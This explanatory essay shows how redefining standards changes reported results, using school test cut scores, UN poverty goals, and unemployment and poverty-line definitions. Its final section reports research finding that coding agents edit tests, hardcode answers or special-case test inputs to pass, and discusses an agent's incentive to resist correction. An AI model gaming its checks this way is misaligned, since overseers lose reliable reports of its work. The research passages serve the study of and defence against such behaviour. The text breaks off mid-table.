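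Walters said he was glad the commission had acted. But his department, the Oklahoma State Department of Education, attributed the decision to "a misunderstanding of the regulatory framework" and postponed that year's results in a notice to schools, *OSTP GRADES 3-8 SCORES DELAYED* (2025).

This time the state warned people. *Understanding Oklahoma's 2025 Assessment Results* (2025), published by the commission's staff at the Oklahoma Office of Educational Quality and Accountability, explained the reasons for the change and told districts to expect lower rates. Before schools got their scores, the office's director, Megan Oftedal, told the press, "It doesn't actually mean students got less smart" (KGOU, *Oklahoma student proficiency expected to drop this year*, 2025).

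The share of third graders proficient in reading then fell from 51 percent to 27 percent, according to KGOU's *Stricter scoring causes major drop in Oklahoma math, reading test results* (2025). The table compares those results with both versions of the 2024 rates in Cognia's report.

| Grade | Proficient in reading, 2024, old cut scores | 2024, new cut scores | 2025, old cut scores restored |
|---|---|---|---|
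| 3 | 28% | 51% | 27% |
| 4 | 24% | 47% | 24% |
| 5 | 26% | 46% | 26% |
| 6 | 25% | 39% | 25% |
| 7 | 20% | 39% | 22% |
| 8 | 18% | 40% | 21% |

Under the old cut scores, reading proficiency in Oklahoma hardly changed in 2024 or 2025, although the published rates rose sharply in the first year and fell sharply in the second. Education Data Center's *Oklahoma* (2025), a newsletter on state test results, leaves 2024 out of the comparison and finds that 24.4 percent of pupils in grades three to eight were proficient in reading in 2023 and 24.3 percent in 2025. The maths rate went from 26.2 to 26.4 percent.

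The eighth-grade row also shows how a new pass mark can hide a possible improvement. The published rate fell by almost half, from 40 percent to 21, but under the old cut scores it would have risen by about 3 points. That rise may be a real gain or an ordinary difference between two groups of children. Even if teachers had helped their pupils read better, the published results would have shown a steep drop.

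Oklahoma had handled an earlier change more openly. In 2017 it raised its cut scores to match NAEP, and proficiency rates dropped by as much as 43 points. According to KGOU, the department held media briefings before it released the results. It also replaced the old 400–990 scale with one from 200 to 399, on which 300 meant proficient. The new range discouraged parents from comparing scores directly across the two scales. In 2024 the department kept the 200–399 scale, so a 300 looked the same as before but was easier to get. Perie objected that the state had chosen to "change things underneath but don't change things on the surface."

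Officials find it easier to be open about a change that makes them look worse, such as raising the pass mark, because they need to explain the fall in the pass rate. Officials who lower it can keep quiet and take credit for the rise.

By the 2025–26 school year, 27 percent of Oklahoma pupils were proficient or better across reading, maths and science, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma school report cards show ongoing academic struggle, some bright spots* (2026). On the same report cards, the graduation rate fell from 82.2 percent to 77.6, largely because the federal government had stopped Oklahoma from counting pupils who take a diploma with fewer maths and science requirements. The state gets a D for chronic absence, and the legislature has passed a law under which a school's absence rate could earn it bonus points but would no longer count against its grade. The change still needs federal approval.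 Schools may well be right that they can't control whether children turn up, but their grades would improve without any more children in class.

### Illinois

Illinois openly lowered its cut scores in 2025 and applied the new ones to tests that pupils had taken that spring. Under the new cut scores, 52 percent of pupils were rated proficient in English and 38 percent in maths, compared with 39.4 and 27.9 percent a year earlier under the old ones.

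Illinois officials argued that the old cut scores were among the highest in the country, didn't match what the state expects at each grade, and confused parents. But they did not publish the new results under the old cut scores or the old results under the new ones. The state superintendent, Tony Sanders, insisted that the rates would have risen anyway but said the state couldn't give the figures, according to Chalkbeat's *More Illinois students are proficient, new test scores show* (2025).

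He may be right, since rates had been creeping up since 2021. But if the state had enough information to know that they would have improved, it is hard to see why it couldn't give a number. Applying a different cut score to existing test scores only requires counting the pupils above it. Robin Steans, who runs the policy group Advance Illinois, accepted that the cut scores probably needed another look, but complained that without a side-by-side comparison nobody could tell how much of the growth was real. Jessica Handy of Stand for Children, another advocacy group, worried that the change would make it harder to follow the recovery from the pandemic.

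Chicago's school district applied the new cut scores to its previous three years of results so that families could compare 2025 with earlier years on one standard. The published rates are misleading by themselves. About 31 percent of Chicago pupils were proficient in English in 2024 under the old cut scores, and 40.6 percent were in 2025 under the new ones. A parent who read only those two numbers would think that almost one child in ten had caught up.

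Illinois could compare results again once the new pass marks had been in place for a year. Chalkbeat (2026) reported that about 56 percent of pupils were proficient in English in 2026, up from 53 percent, and almost 40 percent in maths, up from 38.5 percent. Those smaller rises are much better evidence of improvement than the large ones the year before.

That same year Illinois changed how it rates schools. Under the old system, only the top tenth could be rated "Exemplary", the highest of five ratings. Now any school that meets the criteria can be, and 27 percent are, but this increase doesn't show that schools improved. Sanders had fairly objected that under the old system a school could improve a great deal and still lose its rating because others had improved more. That system also graded schools on a curve, so it couldn't show whether schools in general were getting better. The new one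 can, if comparisons start from 2026 and the state doesn't change the criteria.

Under the new system, the share of Chicago schools rated Exemplary rose from 2 percent to 9 percent, but the share in the bottom two categories also grew.

### Kansas and the problem of a new test

Kansas introduced a new test in 2025 and set new cut scores for it. The state had compared pupils' results on the old test with college entrance scores, advanced courses, graduation rates and success after school, and concluded that the old cut scores didn't match these measures. The Kansas State Department of Education described the change as an adjustment to bring them into line, and reported that an official told the state board, "We are not reducing the rigor." Critics, including the Kansas Policy Institute, a free-market think tank, accused the state of lowering its standards.

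Checking a cut score against what happens to pupils later is a good idea, and it is more than Oklahoma did. How much the check proves depends on the measures used. College entrance scores come from an outside test, but graduation rates depend partly on how strictly schools decide who graduates. If schools have become more lenient, a cut score chosen to match the graduation rate will be lenient too.

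Kansas couldn't apply the old cut scores to the new results because the test itself was new. The department promised its board a concordance table, which shows which scores on two tests count as equivalent. One way to build such a table is to match ranks. If 30 percent of pupils scored above 310 on the old test and 30 percent scored above 520 on the new one, the table lists 310 and 520 as equivalent.

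Matching ranks works if the same pupils took both tests. If one year's pupils took the old test and the next year's took the new one, it assumes that the two groups were equally good, so the table would not show any improvement or decline between the years. The table can help a teacher convert an old score into a new one, but it can't show whether Kansas pupils improved between 2024 and 2025.

Like Illinois, Kansas can now compare two years of results on the same test. KSAL's *Kansas English / Math Scores Improve* (2026) reports that the share of pupils at the top two levels rose by about 1.5 percentage points in English and 2.3 in maths from 2025 to 2026.

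### New York and equating

Sometimes a state lowers the pass mark without changing the standard. If this year's questions are harder than last year's, a pupil who knows just as much will get fewer right, so keeping the old pass mark would be unfair. Equating is the procedure for working out how far to move the mark.

Suppose last year's paper had fifty questions and a pass mark of 30. This year's paper repeats ten of those questions and has forty new ones. Pupils average 6 out of 10 on the repeated questions in both years, which suggests that the two groups are about equally good. On the other forty, last year's pupils averaged 24 and this year's average 20. The new paper seems to be about 4 marks harder, so the pass mark falls from 30 to 26 to keep the standard the same.

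New York's pass marks fell sharply in the 2000s. Diane Ravitch's *The Death and Life of the Great American School System* (2010) reports that a seventh grader needed about 60 percent of the points on the state maths test to be proficient in 2006 and only 44 percent in 2009. Officials attributed the lower marks to harder questions. If that explanation was right, the large rise in New York's proficiency rates over those years was a real improvement and should have appeared on other tests too. But the state's NAEP maths scores hardly moved between 2007 and 2009.

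When tests are equated, teaching to the test can lower the standard without anyone cheating or breaking procedure. Suppose teachers work out which kinds of question come back every year and drill their pupils on them. The average on the ten repeated questions rises from 6 to 8, while the average on the forty new questions, which are no harder than the old ones, stays at 24. The statisticians will take the 8 as a sign that this year's pupils are better. Since these pupils still averaged only 24 on the new questions, the statisticians will conclude that those questions were harder and lower the pass mark.

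To find out whether the questions were harder, an outsider would need the results on the repeated questions and some assurance that schools hadn't prepared for them. A more direct method is to find pupils who have seen neither paper and randomly assign half to take the old one and half the new one. If the new paper is harder, the pupils who take it will get lower marks, and the difference shows how far the pass mark should have fallen.

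New York raised its cut scores in 2010, and the share of pupils rated proficient in maths dropped from 86 percent to 61 percent. The state made the change partly so that a pass would better indicate that a pupil was on track for college, so the drop doesn't prove that the earlier equating was faulty.

### Putting the states on one scale

Researchers can place a state's old cut scores on the NAEP scale even if the state publishes nothing about them. In 2009 the National Center for Education Statistics, the federal agency for education data, published *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto NAEP Scales*, which did this for the tests of 2005 and 2007. The researchers looked up the share of pupils who were proficient on the state's own test in each state's NAEP schools. They then found the NAEP score that the same share of pupils had reached, which is the NAEP equivalent of the state's pass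 mark.

Figures in Cognia's report allow a rough comparison between Oklahoma's cut scores and NAEP's levels. Under the state's 2024 cut scores, 47 percent of fourth graders were proficient in reading. On NAEP in 2022, 55 percent of the state's fourth graders reached Basic and 24 percent reached Proficient. So Oklahoma's 2024 cut score for proficiency was between the two NAEP levels, and closer to Basic. The old cut score, which 24 percent of fourth graders met in 2024, was almost exactly at NAEP's Proficient level.

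The 2009 study found that in 2007, 31 states set the bar for proficient fourth-grade reading below NAEP's Basic level. Most states that had substantially changed their tests since 2005 ended up with an easier standard. A state's proficiency rate was therefore a poor guide to how its pupils compared with those elsewhere.

The comparison is imperfect because state tests and NAEP don't cover quite the same material, and pupils may try less hard on NAEP, which has no consequences for them. The method also can't determine where a state should set its pass mark. But it does show when a state changes its pass mark, because the equivalent NAEP score changes too.

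In the edition based on the 2022 tests, most states' pass marks for fourth-grade reading were within NAEP's Basic range, so standards had generally risen since 2007. Illinois and Kansas have since changed their pass marks, so that edition doesn't show their current ones.

Virginia has often been at or near the bottom of these comparisons. In 2025 its board of education voted to raise the cut scores on the state's reading and maths tests in stages over several years. The gradual increase gives schools time to adjust, but it makes the results harder to interpret. If a school's pupils improve as fast as the cut scores rise, its pass rate will stay the same and the improvement won't show. Parents could see it only if Virginia also published each year's results under the previous year's cut scores.

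## What happens when the definition of poverty or unemployment changes?

Poverty and unemployment figures depend on more choices than a school's pass rate, where the obvious number to change is the passing score. Someone has to decide who counts as poor or unemployed, which group to compare them with, and which year to measure progress from. Changing any of these decisions can change the published figure even if nobody's life has changed.

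### The promise to halve world poverty

At the 1996 World Food Summit in Rome, 186 governments pledged to halve the number of undernourished people by 2015. In the Millennium Declaration of 2000, the UN's member states promised to halve the proportion of people living on less than a dollar a day and the proportion suffering from hunger, also by 2015. This became the first of eight Millennium Development Goals.

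The philosopher Thomas Pogge noticed that "number" had become "proportion" in the promise to reduce extreme poverty. In his Oslo lecture *The First UN Millennium Development Goal*, Pogge (2003) works out how many people could still be extremely poor in 2015 under each version.

In 1996 about 1,300 million people were extremely poor, so halving the number would have left 650 million. By 2000 the estimate was 1,170 million, or 19.3 percent of the world's population. The UN expected a world population of 7,197 million in 2015, so a promise to halve the share to 9.6 percent would have allowed 694 million people to be extremely poor.

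The Declaration named no starting year, and the UN tracked progress from 1990, when 24.5 percent of the world's people were extremely poor. Half that share came to 883 million people in 2015. The UN also applied the goal region by region. Pogge simplifies this by leaving out the rich countries, where hardly anyone is that poor. In the developing countries, the share was 31.4 percent in 1990. Half of that share of an expected population of 5,967 million is 937 million.

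| Version of the promise | Extremely poor people allowed in 2015 |
|---|---|
| Halve the number, starting from 1996 | 650 million |
| Halve the share of the world's population, starting from 2000 | 694 million |
| Halve the share of the world's population, starting from 1990 | 883 million |
| Halve the share of developing countries' population, starting from 1990 | 937 million |

The world could meet the last version of the target with 287 million more people in extreme poverty than the first version allowed. The abstract of Pogge's published paper, *The First United Nations Millennium Development Goal* (2004), has different estimates. By those figures, the goal requires cutting the number of extremely poor people by 19 percent, from 1,094 million to 883.5 million. Halving the number would leave 547 million, so more than 336 million extra people could remain poor.

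Backdating the baseline seems the hardest of these changes to defend, since it let governments count China's progress in the 1990s towards a promise they hadn't yet made. By itself, it would have made almost no difference. Halving the 1990 total of 1,292 million extremely poor people would have allowed 646 million, slightly fewer than the 650 million in the first row. Backdating mattered because the goal was now to halve the proportion of people who were poor instead of the number. The UN expected the population of developing countries to grow by 45 percent between 1990 and 2015, which raised the permitted number of poor people from 646 million to 937 million.

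One weakness in Pogge's comparison is that he applies the Rome pledge, which was about hunger, to income poverty, so the figure of 650 million is his extension of the promise. But the same switch happened with hunger. An article published by IAI, a British debate platform, gives the official estimate for 1996 as 788 million undernourished people, which made the target 394 million. By 2000 the estimate had risen to 833 million, and the article claims that governments weakened the goal because of this. If so, they rewrote the standard like the pupil with the answer key, but the order of events alone doesn't prove the motive.

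A defender of the UN could reply that a proportion is the better measure. If a country's population doubles and the number of poor people stays the same, a child born there is half as likely to be poor, which is surely progress. That is a good reason to choose a proportion from the start, but a weaker reason to replace one promise with another while still describing both as "halving".

The UN didn't hide the baseline either. *Are the MDGs feasible?* (Vandemoortele, 2002) described the targets as running from 1990 to 2015 more than a year before Pogge's lecture, so anyone who followed the subject could have known the start date. Still, progress made before 2000 wasn't a result of the promise.

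The most important reply is that poverty really did fall. A press report that Pogge quotes in a later paper says the world met the poverty target five years early. According to the World Bank's *Poverty* page, the number of extremely poor people, by the Bank's current definition, fell from around 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026. The size of the fall depends on the poverty line. *How world poverty is measured and tracked*, a paper that repeats Pogge's criticisms, reports that doubling the line would turn a 23 percent fall in the number of poor people between 1990 and 2005 into a 2 percent rise. Still, the longer record makes it hard to believe that the progress came only from how poverty was defined.

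### Counting the unemployed in Britain

Until October 1982, the British government counted people as unemployed if they had registered for work at a jobcentre. It then switched to counting people who claimed benefits because they were unemployed. The old count that month was about 3.3 million, and the new one was 246,000 lower. Over the previous year, the difference had usually been 170,000 to 190,000.

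The employment secretary, Norman Tebbit, explained the change to MPs (Hansard, 1982). Unemployed people used to have to visit both a jobcentre and a benefit office. The government had made the jobcentre visit voluntary, which would save £10 million a year and 1,350 staff but left the jobcentre records incomplete. Tebbit added that the computerised benefit records were more accurate. Under the old system, people could stay in the count for a fortnight or more after starting work.

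Opposition MPs accused him of manipulating the figures with an election approaching. Their better argument was that claiming benefit isn't the same as looking for work. A woman who wanted a job but had no right to benefit could register and be included in the old count, but the new one excluded her.

A labour force survey avoids this problem by asking a sample of people whether they have a job and whether they are looking for one. The nearest equivalent in the 1982 debate was the census of April 1981, which asked similar questions and found 2,496,000 unemployed people. For the same month, the old jobcentre count was 2,426,000, about 3 percent below the census. The new benefit count was 2,279,000, about 9 percent below, although Tebbit presented it as more accurate than the old one.

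He may still have been right about the quality of the records. The old count included some people who had already found work and missed others who were looking without registering, and these errors partly cancelled out. A written answer in Hansard attributes 108,000 of the October difference to the more up-to-date records, which leaves 138,000 for the change in coverage. The new system reduced the first error but increased the second, so the total could be less accurate even if the records were better.

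The government was open about the change. In July 1982 Tebbit told Parliament that leaving out people who didn't claim would lower the total, according to Hansard. In November he published a year of figures on both bases, and within days the government had recalculated the series back to January 1979. The change lowered the count by 190,000, which could hardly hide the rise in unemployment. On a consistent claimant basis, seasonally adjusted and excluding school leavers, the count rose from 1.16 million in June 1979 to 3.11 million in December 1984 (Hansard, 1986).

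The longer-term problem was that the count now depended on who could claim benefit. In 1988 a minister told Parliament that the government had changed the method of calculation only twice since 1979, according to Hansard (1988). Radical Statistics, a group of critical statisticians, lists many more changes because it includes changes to benefit rules. In June 1983, for example, school leavers lost the right to claim before September, which the group estimates removed 100,000 to 200,000 people from the count. Both sides could be right, since they meant different things by a change. Once unemployment is officially defined as claiming benefit, a government can lower the official figure by tightening the benefit rules, without changing the method of calculation.

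A survey is less vulnerable because a school leaver who can no longer claim benefits can still tell an interviewer that he is looking for a job.

### China leaves out its students

China's urban unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24 reached a record 21.3 percent in June 2023. In August the National Bureau of Statistics stopped publishing the figure, saying its survey method "needs to be improved and optimised", according to Times Higher Education's *China pauses youth unemployment updates amid graduate jobs crisis* (2023). The bureau resumed publication the following January with a rate of 14.9 percent for December, using a new series that covers the same ages but leaves out students.

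Under the old method, a person counted as unemployed if he had no job, had looked for one in the past three months and could start within two weeks, according to a Chinese broker's note, *如何理解青年失业率统计口径调整？* (Shao and Dong, 2024). A student looking for weekend work could meet all three tests. Xinhua's *China's unemployment rate drops to 5.2 pct in 2023* (2024) reports the bureau's reasons for the change. Students make up more than 60 percent of the urban population aged 16 to 24, and the bureau wanted a figure for young people who have entered the job market.

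It is reasonable to want to count students separately, because a student who can't find a few hours of work in a café is in a different position from a graduate who can't find any job, and a government would help them in different ways. The bureau also began publishing a separate rate for people aged 25 to 29, which was 6.1 percent in December 2023. But the usual international definition counts students who are looking for work as unemployed, and some of them badly need the money.

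The 60 percent figure doesn't show how much difference the change made. An unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by everyone who is either working or looking for work. Most students do neither, so the calculation never included them. Suppose 1,000 young people are working or looking for work, and 200 of them are unemployed, a rate of 20 percent. Suppose also that 200 of the 1,000 are students. If 80 of those students are unemployed, leaving students out lowers the rate to 15 percent (120 out of 800). If only 20 are unemployed, leaving students out raises it to 22.5 percent (180 out of 800). The rate falls only if students who want work find it harder to get than other young people do.

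Youth unemployment also tends to rise in summer and fall in winter, according to Bloomberg's *China Says Youth Jobless Rate Excluding Students Was 14.9%* (2024), which reported that economists wanted the past figures recalculated without students. The drop from 21.3 percent in June to 14.9 percent in December therefore combines the effects of the new definition, the season and any real change in the job market. The Independent called the improvement "apparent", which seems right.

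China's youth unemployment rate, which now excludes students, reached 18.9 percent in August 2025, the highest since the definition changed, and was 18.9 percent again in August 2026, according to Anadolu Agency's *Çin'de genç işsizlik oranı eylülde azaldı* (2026). Both figures use the new definition, so they can be compared, and they show no improvement over the year. Neither shows whether youth unemployment was lower than in 2023, when the rate was 21.3 percent with students included, because counting students could put the newer rate above or below that figure.

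The new definition, which separates students from other young people, is much easier to defend than the suspension. But the bureau could have made its case for the definition before the rate reached a record, and that case would have been just as strong if the bureau had kept publishing the old series alongside the new one.

### The World Bank raises the poverty line

In June 2025 the World Bank raised its line for extreme poverty from $2.15 a day to $3.00. Its estimate of the number of extremely poor people in 2022 rose from 713 million to 838 million, or from 9.0 to 10.5 percent of the world's population.

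The amounts are in international dollars, which allow for differences in the cost of living between countries. The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) explains how the Bank chose the new line. It converted the national poverty lines of 23 low-income countries using 2021 price data, then rounded the median, Burkina Faso's $3.04, to $3.00. The previous line was also a median of low-income countries' lines, with 2017 prices.

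Part of the increase in the line is inflation, because a 2021 dollar buys less than a 2017 one. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) separates the effect of the World Bank's new data from the effect of raising the line by more than inflation. Before the update, the Bank estimated that about 690 million people were in extreme poverty in 2024. Its new data showed that the poorest people had higher incomes than it had thought. If the line had risen only with US inflation, to $2.38, the estimate would have dropped to about 540 million. With the line at $3.00, it was 817 million. The new data therefore lowered the count by about 150 million, and the higher line raised it by about 275 million.

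The Bank's best reason for the higher line is that several poor countries had begun to ask households about their spending in more detail, which uncovered consumption that earlier surveys had missed. Those countries raised their national poverty lines to match. If they had kept the old lines, the new questions would have lowered measured poverty, although nobody had any more to eat. Keeping a standard fixed therefore does not prevent a false improvement when the way of measuring performance changes.

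This reason is weaker for a country that still uses its old survey, because the higher line increases the number of people counted as poor without any matching rise in recorded consumption.

Michail Moatsos, an economist who studies global poverty, makes a broader complaint in The India Forum's *Oops! ... The World Bank Did it Again* (2025). The Bank has changed the international poverty line twice since a commission advised it to leave the line alone until 2030. He points out that the Bank's estimate of India's poverty rate in 2011 was 22.8 percent with one set of international prices, 16.2 percent with the next and 27.1 percent with the latest. He concludes that no country should use the international line to judge its own policies, and the Bank itself recommends national lines for that purpose.

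These are serious objections to the method, but they don't show that the Bank was gaming its figures. The Bank wants to reduce extreme poverty to 3 percent or less by 2030, and the revision moved it further from that goal. It now expects the rate to be 9 percent. The Bank also applied its usual rule and still publishes estimates based on the old prices. If it had wanted a particular result, the changes would probably have been more consistent. At the next-higher poverty line, which rose from $3.65 to $4.20, the revision reduced the estimated number of poor people by 180 million, mostly because of the new Indian data.

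Making the figures look worse doesn't by itself make a revision trustworthy, though. This revision raised the estimate for 1990 by 6 percentage points and the estimate for 2022 by only 1.5. As a result, the estimated number of people who escaped extreme poverty between those years rose from 1.3 billion to 1.5 billion. A critic could say that the Bank had made its long-term record look better even as its present record looked worse. An organisation that fights poverty might also find it easier to raise money for a bigger problem. Neither possibility is evidence of bad faith, and the Bank's earlier revisions didn't all go the same way. Pogge notes that when the Bank replaced $1 in 1985 prices with $1.08 in 1993 prices, the poverty line lost almost a fifth of its buying power in the United States.

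### Four kinds of redefinition

A new definition changes who counts as poor or unemployed. Suppose 200 people in a town of 1,000 are poor, a rate of 20 percent. If the council lowers the poverty line and 50 people who were just below the old line are above the new one, the rate falls to 15 percent. As with a school's cut score, the effect depends on how many people are near the line, so it can differ from year to year and change the trend as well as the level. Britain changed its definition of unemployment when it switched from counting registered jobseekers to counting claimants, and the World Bank changed its definition of poverty when it adopted a new poverty line.

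A new baseline changes the progress a council can report but not the current poverty rate. Suppose the rate is now 20 percent and the council has promised to halve poverty. If it measures from a year when the rate was 24 percent, it has to reach 12 percent. If it measures from an earlier year when the rate was 36 percent, it has to reach 18 percent and is only 2 points away.

When the council changes the denominator, it divides the same 200 poor people by a different group. The new rate can mislead whether it is higher or lower. The UN made its target easier when it compared the poor with the population of developing countries instead of the whole world, because the population of developing countries was growing faster. The change also raised the 1990 rate from 24.5 to 31.4 percent, which made the standard look stricter.

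Changing the population being counted adds people to both parts of the fraction or removes them, as China did with its students. The rate can then rise or fall, depending on whether the people who leave are worse off than those who stay.

Outsiders can undo some of these changes more easily than others. Undoing a change of baseline takes one old figure, and undoing a change of denominator takes the two population totals. Pogge could do both calculations from published tables. A change of definition is harder to undo because it requires detailed records, such as how many people have incomes between the old poverty line and the new one. A change of population requires separate figures for the group no longer counted. For China, those figures are how many students were working and how many were looking for work.

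## How do machine-learning systems come to change their own tests?

A machine-learning system can change its own test only if somebody has given it access to the test, unlike a government, which can change how it counts the unemployed because it runs the count. A program that learns to tell cats from dogs may overfit, but nothing it outputs can change the labels in the researcher's file.

A coding agent, by contrast, is a language model (a program that generates text) that can also run commands on a computer. It can open and edit files and run tests, and the tests that decide whether it has succeeded are often files in the same folder as the code it is working on.

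### How training raises a reward

Companies train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task, receives a number called a reward, and training adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward function is the rule that sets this number. For a coding task, it can be as simple as 1 if the program passes every test and 0 if it doesn't.

*The Verification Horizon* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team builds such tasks. The team takes a bug that programmers have already fixed in a public project, returns the code to its state before the fix, and keeps the tests that came with the fix. They confirm that the broken code fails the tests and the repaired code passes them. The model then gets a description of the bug and tries to fix it.

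Suppose a model attempts one of these bugs 100 times. It tries to fix the bug in 95 attempts and succeeds in 30. In the other five it edits the tests, and all five pass. Training makes the behaviour in all 35 passing attempts more likely, because each received a reward of 1. Editing the tests worked every time, while trying to fix the bug worked less than a third of the time. Editing is therefore likely to become more common, even if the model doesn't plan or understand this.

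Bad work can also pass tests that nobody has changed. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined attempts that tests had selected for the training data of an open coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. Of the 873 attempts that Rajan could check, 19.4 percent behaved differently from the reference fix on a case that the bug report described. Many of those differences were harmless, but an AI reviewer judged 6.9 percent of the 873 to be wrong fixes. One of these recognised the random numbers that the test used and looked up the answers in a table. No human reviewed these verdicts, and a second AI reviewer found more wrong fixes than the first.

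### Reward tampering

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish the intended reward, which encourages the task the designers had in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the system receives. Reward tampering means raising the observed reward by changing the rule or process that computes it instead of doing the task.

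They exclude what they call gaming, where the system finds an unintended way to score well without changing the reward process. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, mention an old example. GenProg, a program that wrote code by a kind of artificial evolution, had to sort a list. It left the test unchanged and returned an empty list, which passed because the test only checked that the items were in order.

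Everitt and colleagues illustrate their theory with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks, so two diamonds and one rock give a reward of 1. The agent could tamper with the reward function by changing the minus sign to a plus, which is like rewriting the answer key and would raise the reward to 3. It could also tamper with the function's input, which is closer to falsifying the record. For instance, it could make a camera register the rock as a third diamond, which would also raise the reward to 3.

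On one account, an agent has an incentive to tamper if it can change the reward process and the change would increase its observed reward. A diagram can show the possible causes and effects, with arrows from each cause to its effects. If no chain of arrows runs from the agent's actions through the reward function to the reward, the agent can't gain reward by changing the function. If there is such a chain, tampering might increase the reward, but the diagram alone can't prove that it does. Locking the answer key so that the agent can't change it removes the chain.

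### Judging a plan by the old tests or the new ones

Suppose a coding agent has ten tests to pass and two possible plans. If it does the work honestly, its program will pass six. If it rewrites the tests to suit a worse program, that program would pass all ten new tests but only two of the originals.

| Plan | Score under the tests in place afterwards | Score under the present tests |
|---|---|---|
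| Do the work | 6 | 6 |
| Rewrite the tests | 10 | 2 |

An agent that judges each plan by the reward function it will have afterwards gives doing the work a 6 and rewriting the tests a 10, so it rewrites the tests. If it judges both plans by its present function instead, rewriting the tests scores only 2, and it does the work. Everitt and colleagues call the second approach current-RF optimization (RF stands for reward function) and trace the idea to several earlier papers.

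The sceptical parent used the same method when she marked her child's second set of answers by the old key. In that example's notation, the first agent looks for the plan with the highest S(a₂, k₂), and the second looks for the plan with the highest S(a₂, k₁). Unlike the parent, the second agent does this scoring before it acts.

This remedy assumes that the agent plans and can predict how its work would do on the original tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee either. It computes the reward after the attempt, using whatever tests are then in place. Unless somebody restores the original tests before scoring, training favours the first agent's behaviour.

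It also assumes that the present tests are good. If they are poor, the second agent will still do well on them, and it has no reason to avoid gaming them. The second agent could also fool the camera, because doing so would earn a high score under the original rule. Everitt and colleagues treat fooling the camera as a separate problem with its own solutions.

The present tests may also contain a mistake that the user wants to correct. Suppose one of the ten requires a wrong answer, and the agent could write a program that gives it. Once the user corrects the test, the agent will write a program that gives the right answer instead, which would lose a mark under the agent's present function. An agent that foresees this has a reason to prevent the correction, and Everitt and colleagues count preventing an update as tampering too.

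*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposed an agent that can learn what its goal should be. The agent starts out unsure which utility function (a rule that assigns a value to every outcome) is right, and treats its experience as evidence. An online essay, *Value learners & wireheading*, explains the idea with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to a customer's home or workplace.

Suppose the customer is equally likely to be at home or at work, a correct delivery earns 10 points, and finding out where he is subtracts 1 point. The drone's present goal is an even mixture of "deliver to home" and "deliver to work", so either destination is worth 5 points. If the drone judges by that mixture, finding out first is worth only 4, so it delivers without finding out. Dewey's agent evaluates each future by the values it would hold in that future. After finding out, it would know which destination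 was right, so finding out first is worth 9.

This looks uncomfortably like the first agent, which judged its plan by the tests it was about to write. But Dewey's designers have to specify what counts as evidence about the right goal. A message from the customer should count, but not one the drone sent itself. If the rule accepts both, the drone could send itself a message saying that the customer is at whichever address is nearer, and treat it as evidence. Dewey's agent can accept corrections that the second agent might resist, but only if the designers get the rule of evidence right and the agent can't change it.

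### Tests that an honest program can't pass

The theory explains when tampering would benefit a system, but not how often real systems do it. Ordinary test results don't help much, because a program can pass by being correct or by taking a shortcut. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, October 2025) solved this problem by using tests that contradict the written instructions. A program can pass these tests only by violating the instructions, so the pass rate is the rate of cheating and the ideal score is zero.

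ImpossibleBench adapts 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest puzzles. Each task has two impossible versions. The "one-off" version changes a single expected answer, so the instructions might describe a function that should return 2 for a certain input while the test requires 3. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds a contradictory one, so the function has to return both 2 and 3 for that input.

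An AI model wrote the altered tests. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers removed any altered test that the reference solution or the unmodified code could pass. They told the models being tested to follow the written specification and leave the tests alone. In the main experiments, they also told the models to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. The models could still edit the test files and submit up to ten times.

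GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50 percent of the conflicting tasks, and OpenAI's o3 on 49 percent. The models cheated much less on the contest puzzles, where GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9 percent of the one-off versions. Anthropic's Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than its older Sonnet 3.7. All these models date from 2025.

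Some models edited the tests. Others left the test files alone but wrote code that recognised the test inputs, gave different answers when a test repeated the same input, or changed what the program treated as equal. This last method arguably rewrites the standard too, because the program's answer stays wrong and only the comparison changes. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, test editing made up more than 79 percent of the cheating that Zhong and colleagues classified for the Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods.

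Clearer instructions greatly reduced cheating on the puzzles. Zhong and colleagues tried four wordings of the instructions on the conflicting version. With the two loosest, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85 percent of the time. The strictest wording, which was to stop if a test was wrong and not to shape the code around it, reduced the rates to 1 percent for GPT-5 and 33 percent for o3. On the real bugs, replacing a loose instruction with a strict one made much less difference, reducing GPT-5's rate from 66 to 54 percent and Opus 4.1's from 55 to 50 percent.

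Letting models end the task by flagging it for a human reduced cheating much more in OpenAI's models than in Opus 4.1. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent.

Hiding the tests almost eliminated successful cheating, but it also made the models worse at the original, solvable tasks because they had less information to work from. When the researchers instead gave the models read-only access to the tests and undid any changes before scoring, performance on those tasks recovered. This approach helped a lot with Opus 4.1, which mainly edited tests, but it couldn't stop a model from tailoring its code to the tests it could read.

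### Problems with more than one right answer

An honest model can only fail ImpossibleBench. EvilGenie, which Gabor and colleagues released in November 2025 and revised in May 2026, tests what coding agents do when most problems are solvable. It has 154 difficult contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Each agent gets a folder with the problem, a test file and a script that runs the tests, and can edit all of them. The researchers hid some other tests from the agents.

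They classed nine problems as ambiguous because the tests rejected some valid answers or contained a mistake. For example, a problem may allow several correct outputs while its test accepts only one, for no stated reason. The other 145 were unambiguous. The table gives the May 2026 edition's results for three commercial coding agents running models from 2025. "Hardcoded" means the agent supplied answers to particular tests instead of solving the problem.

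| Behaviour | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded answers, 145 unambiguous problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
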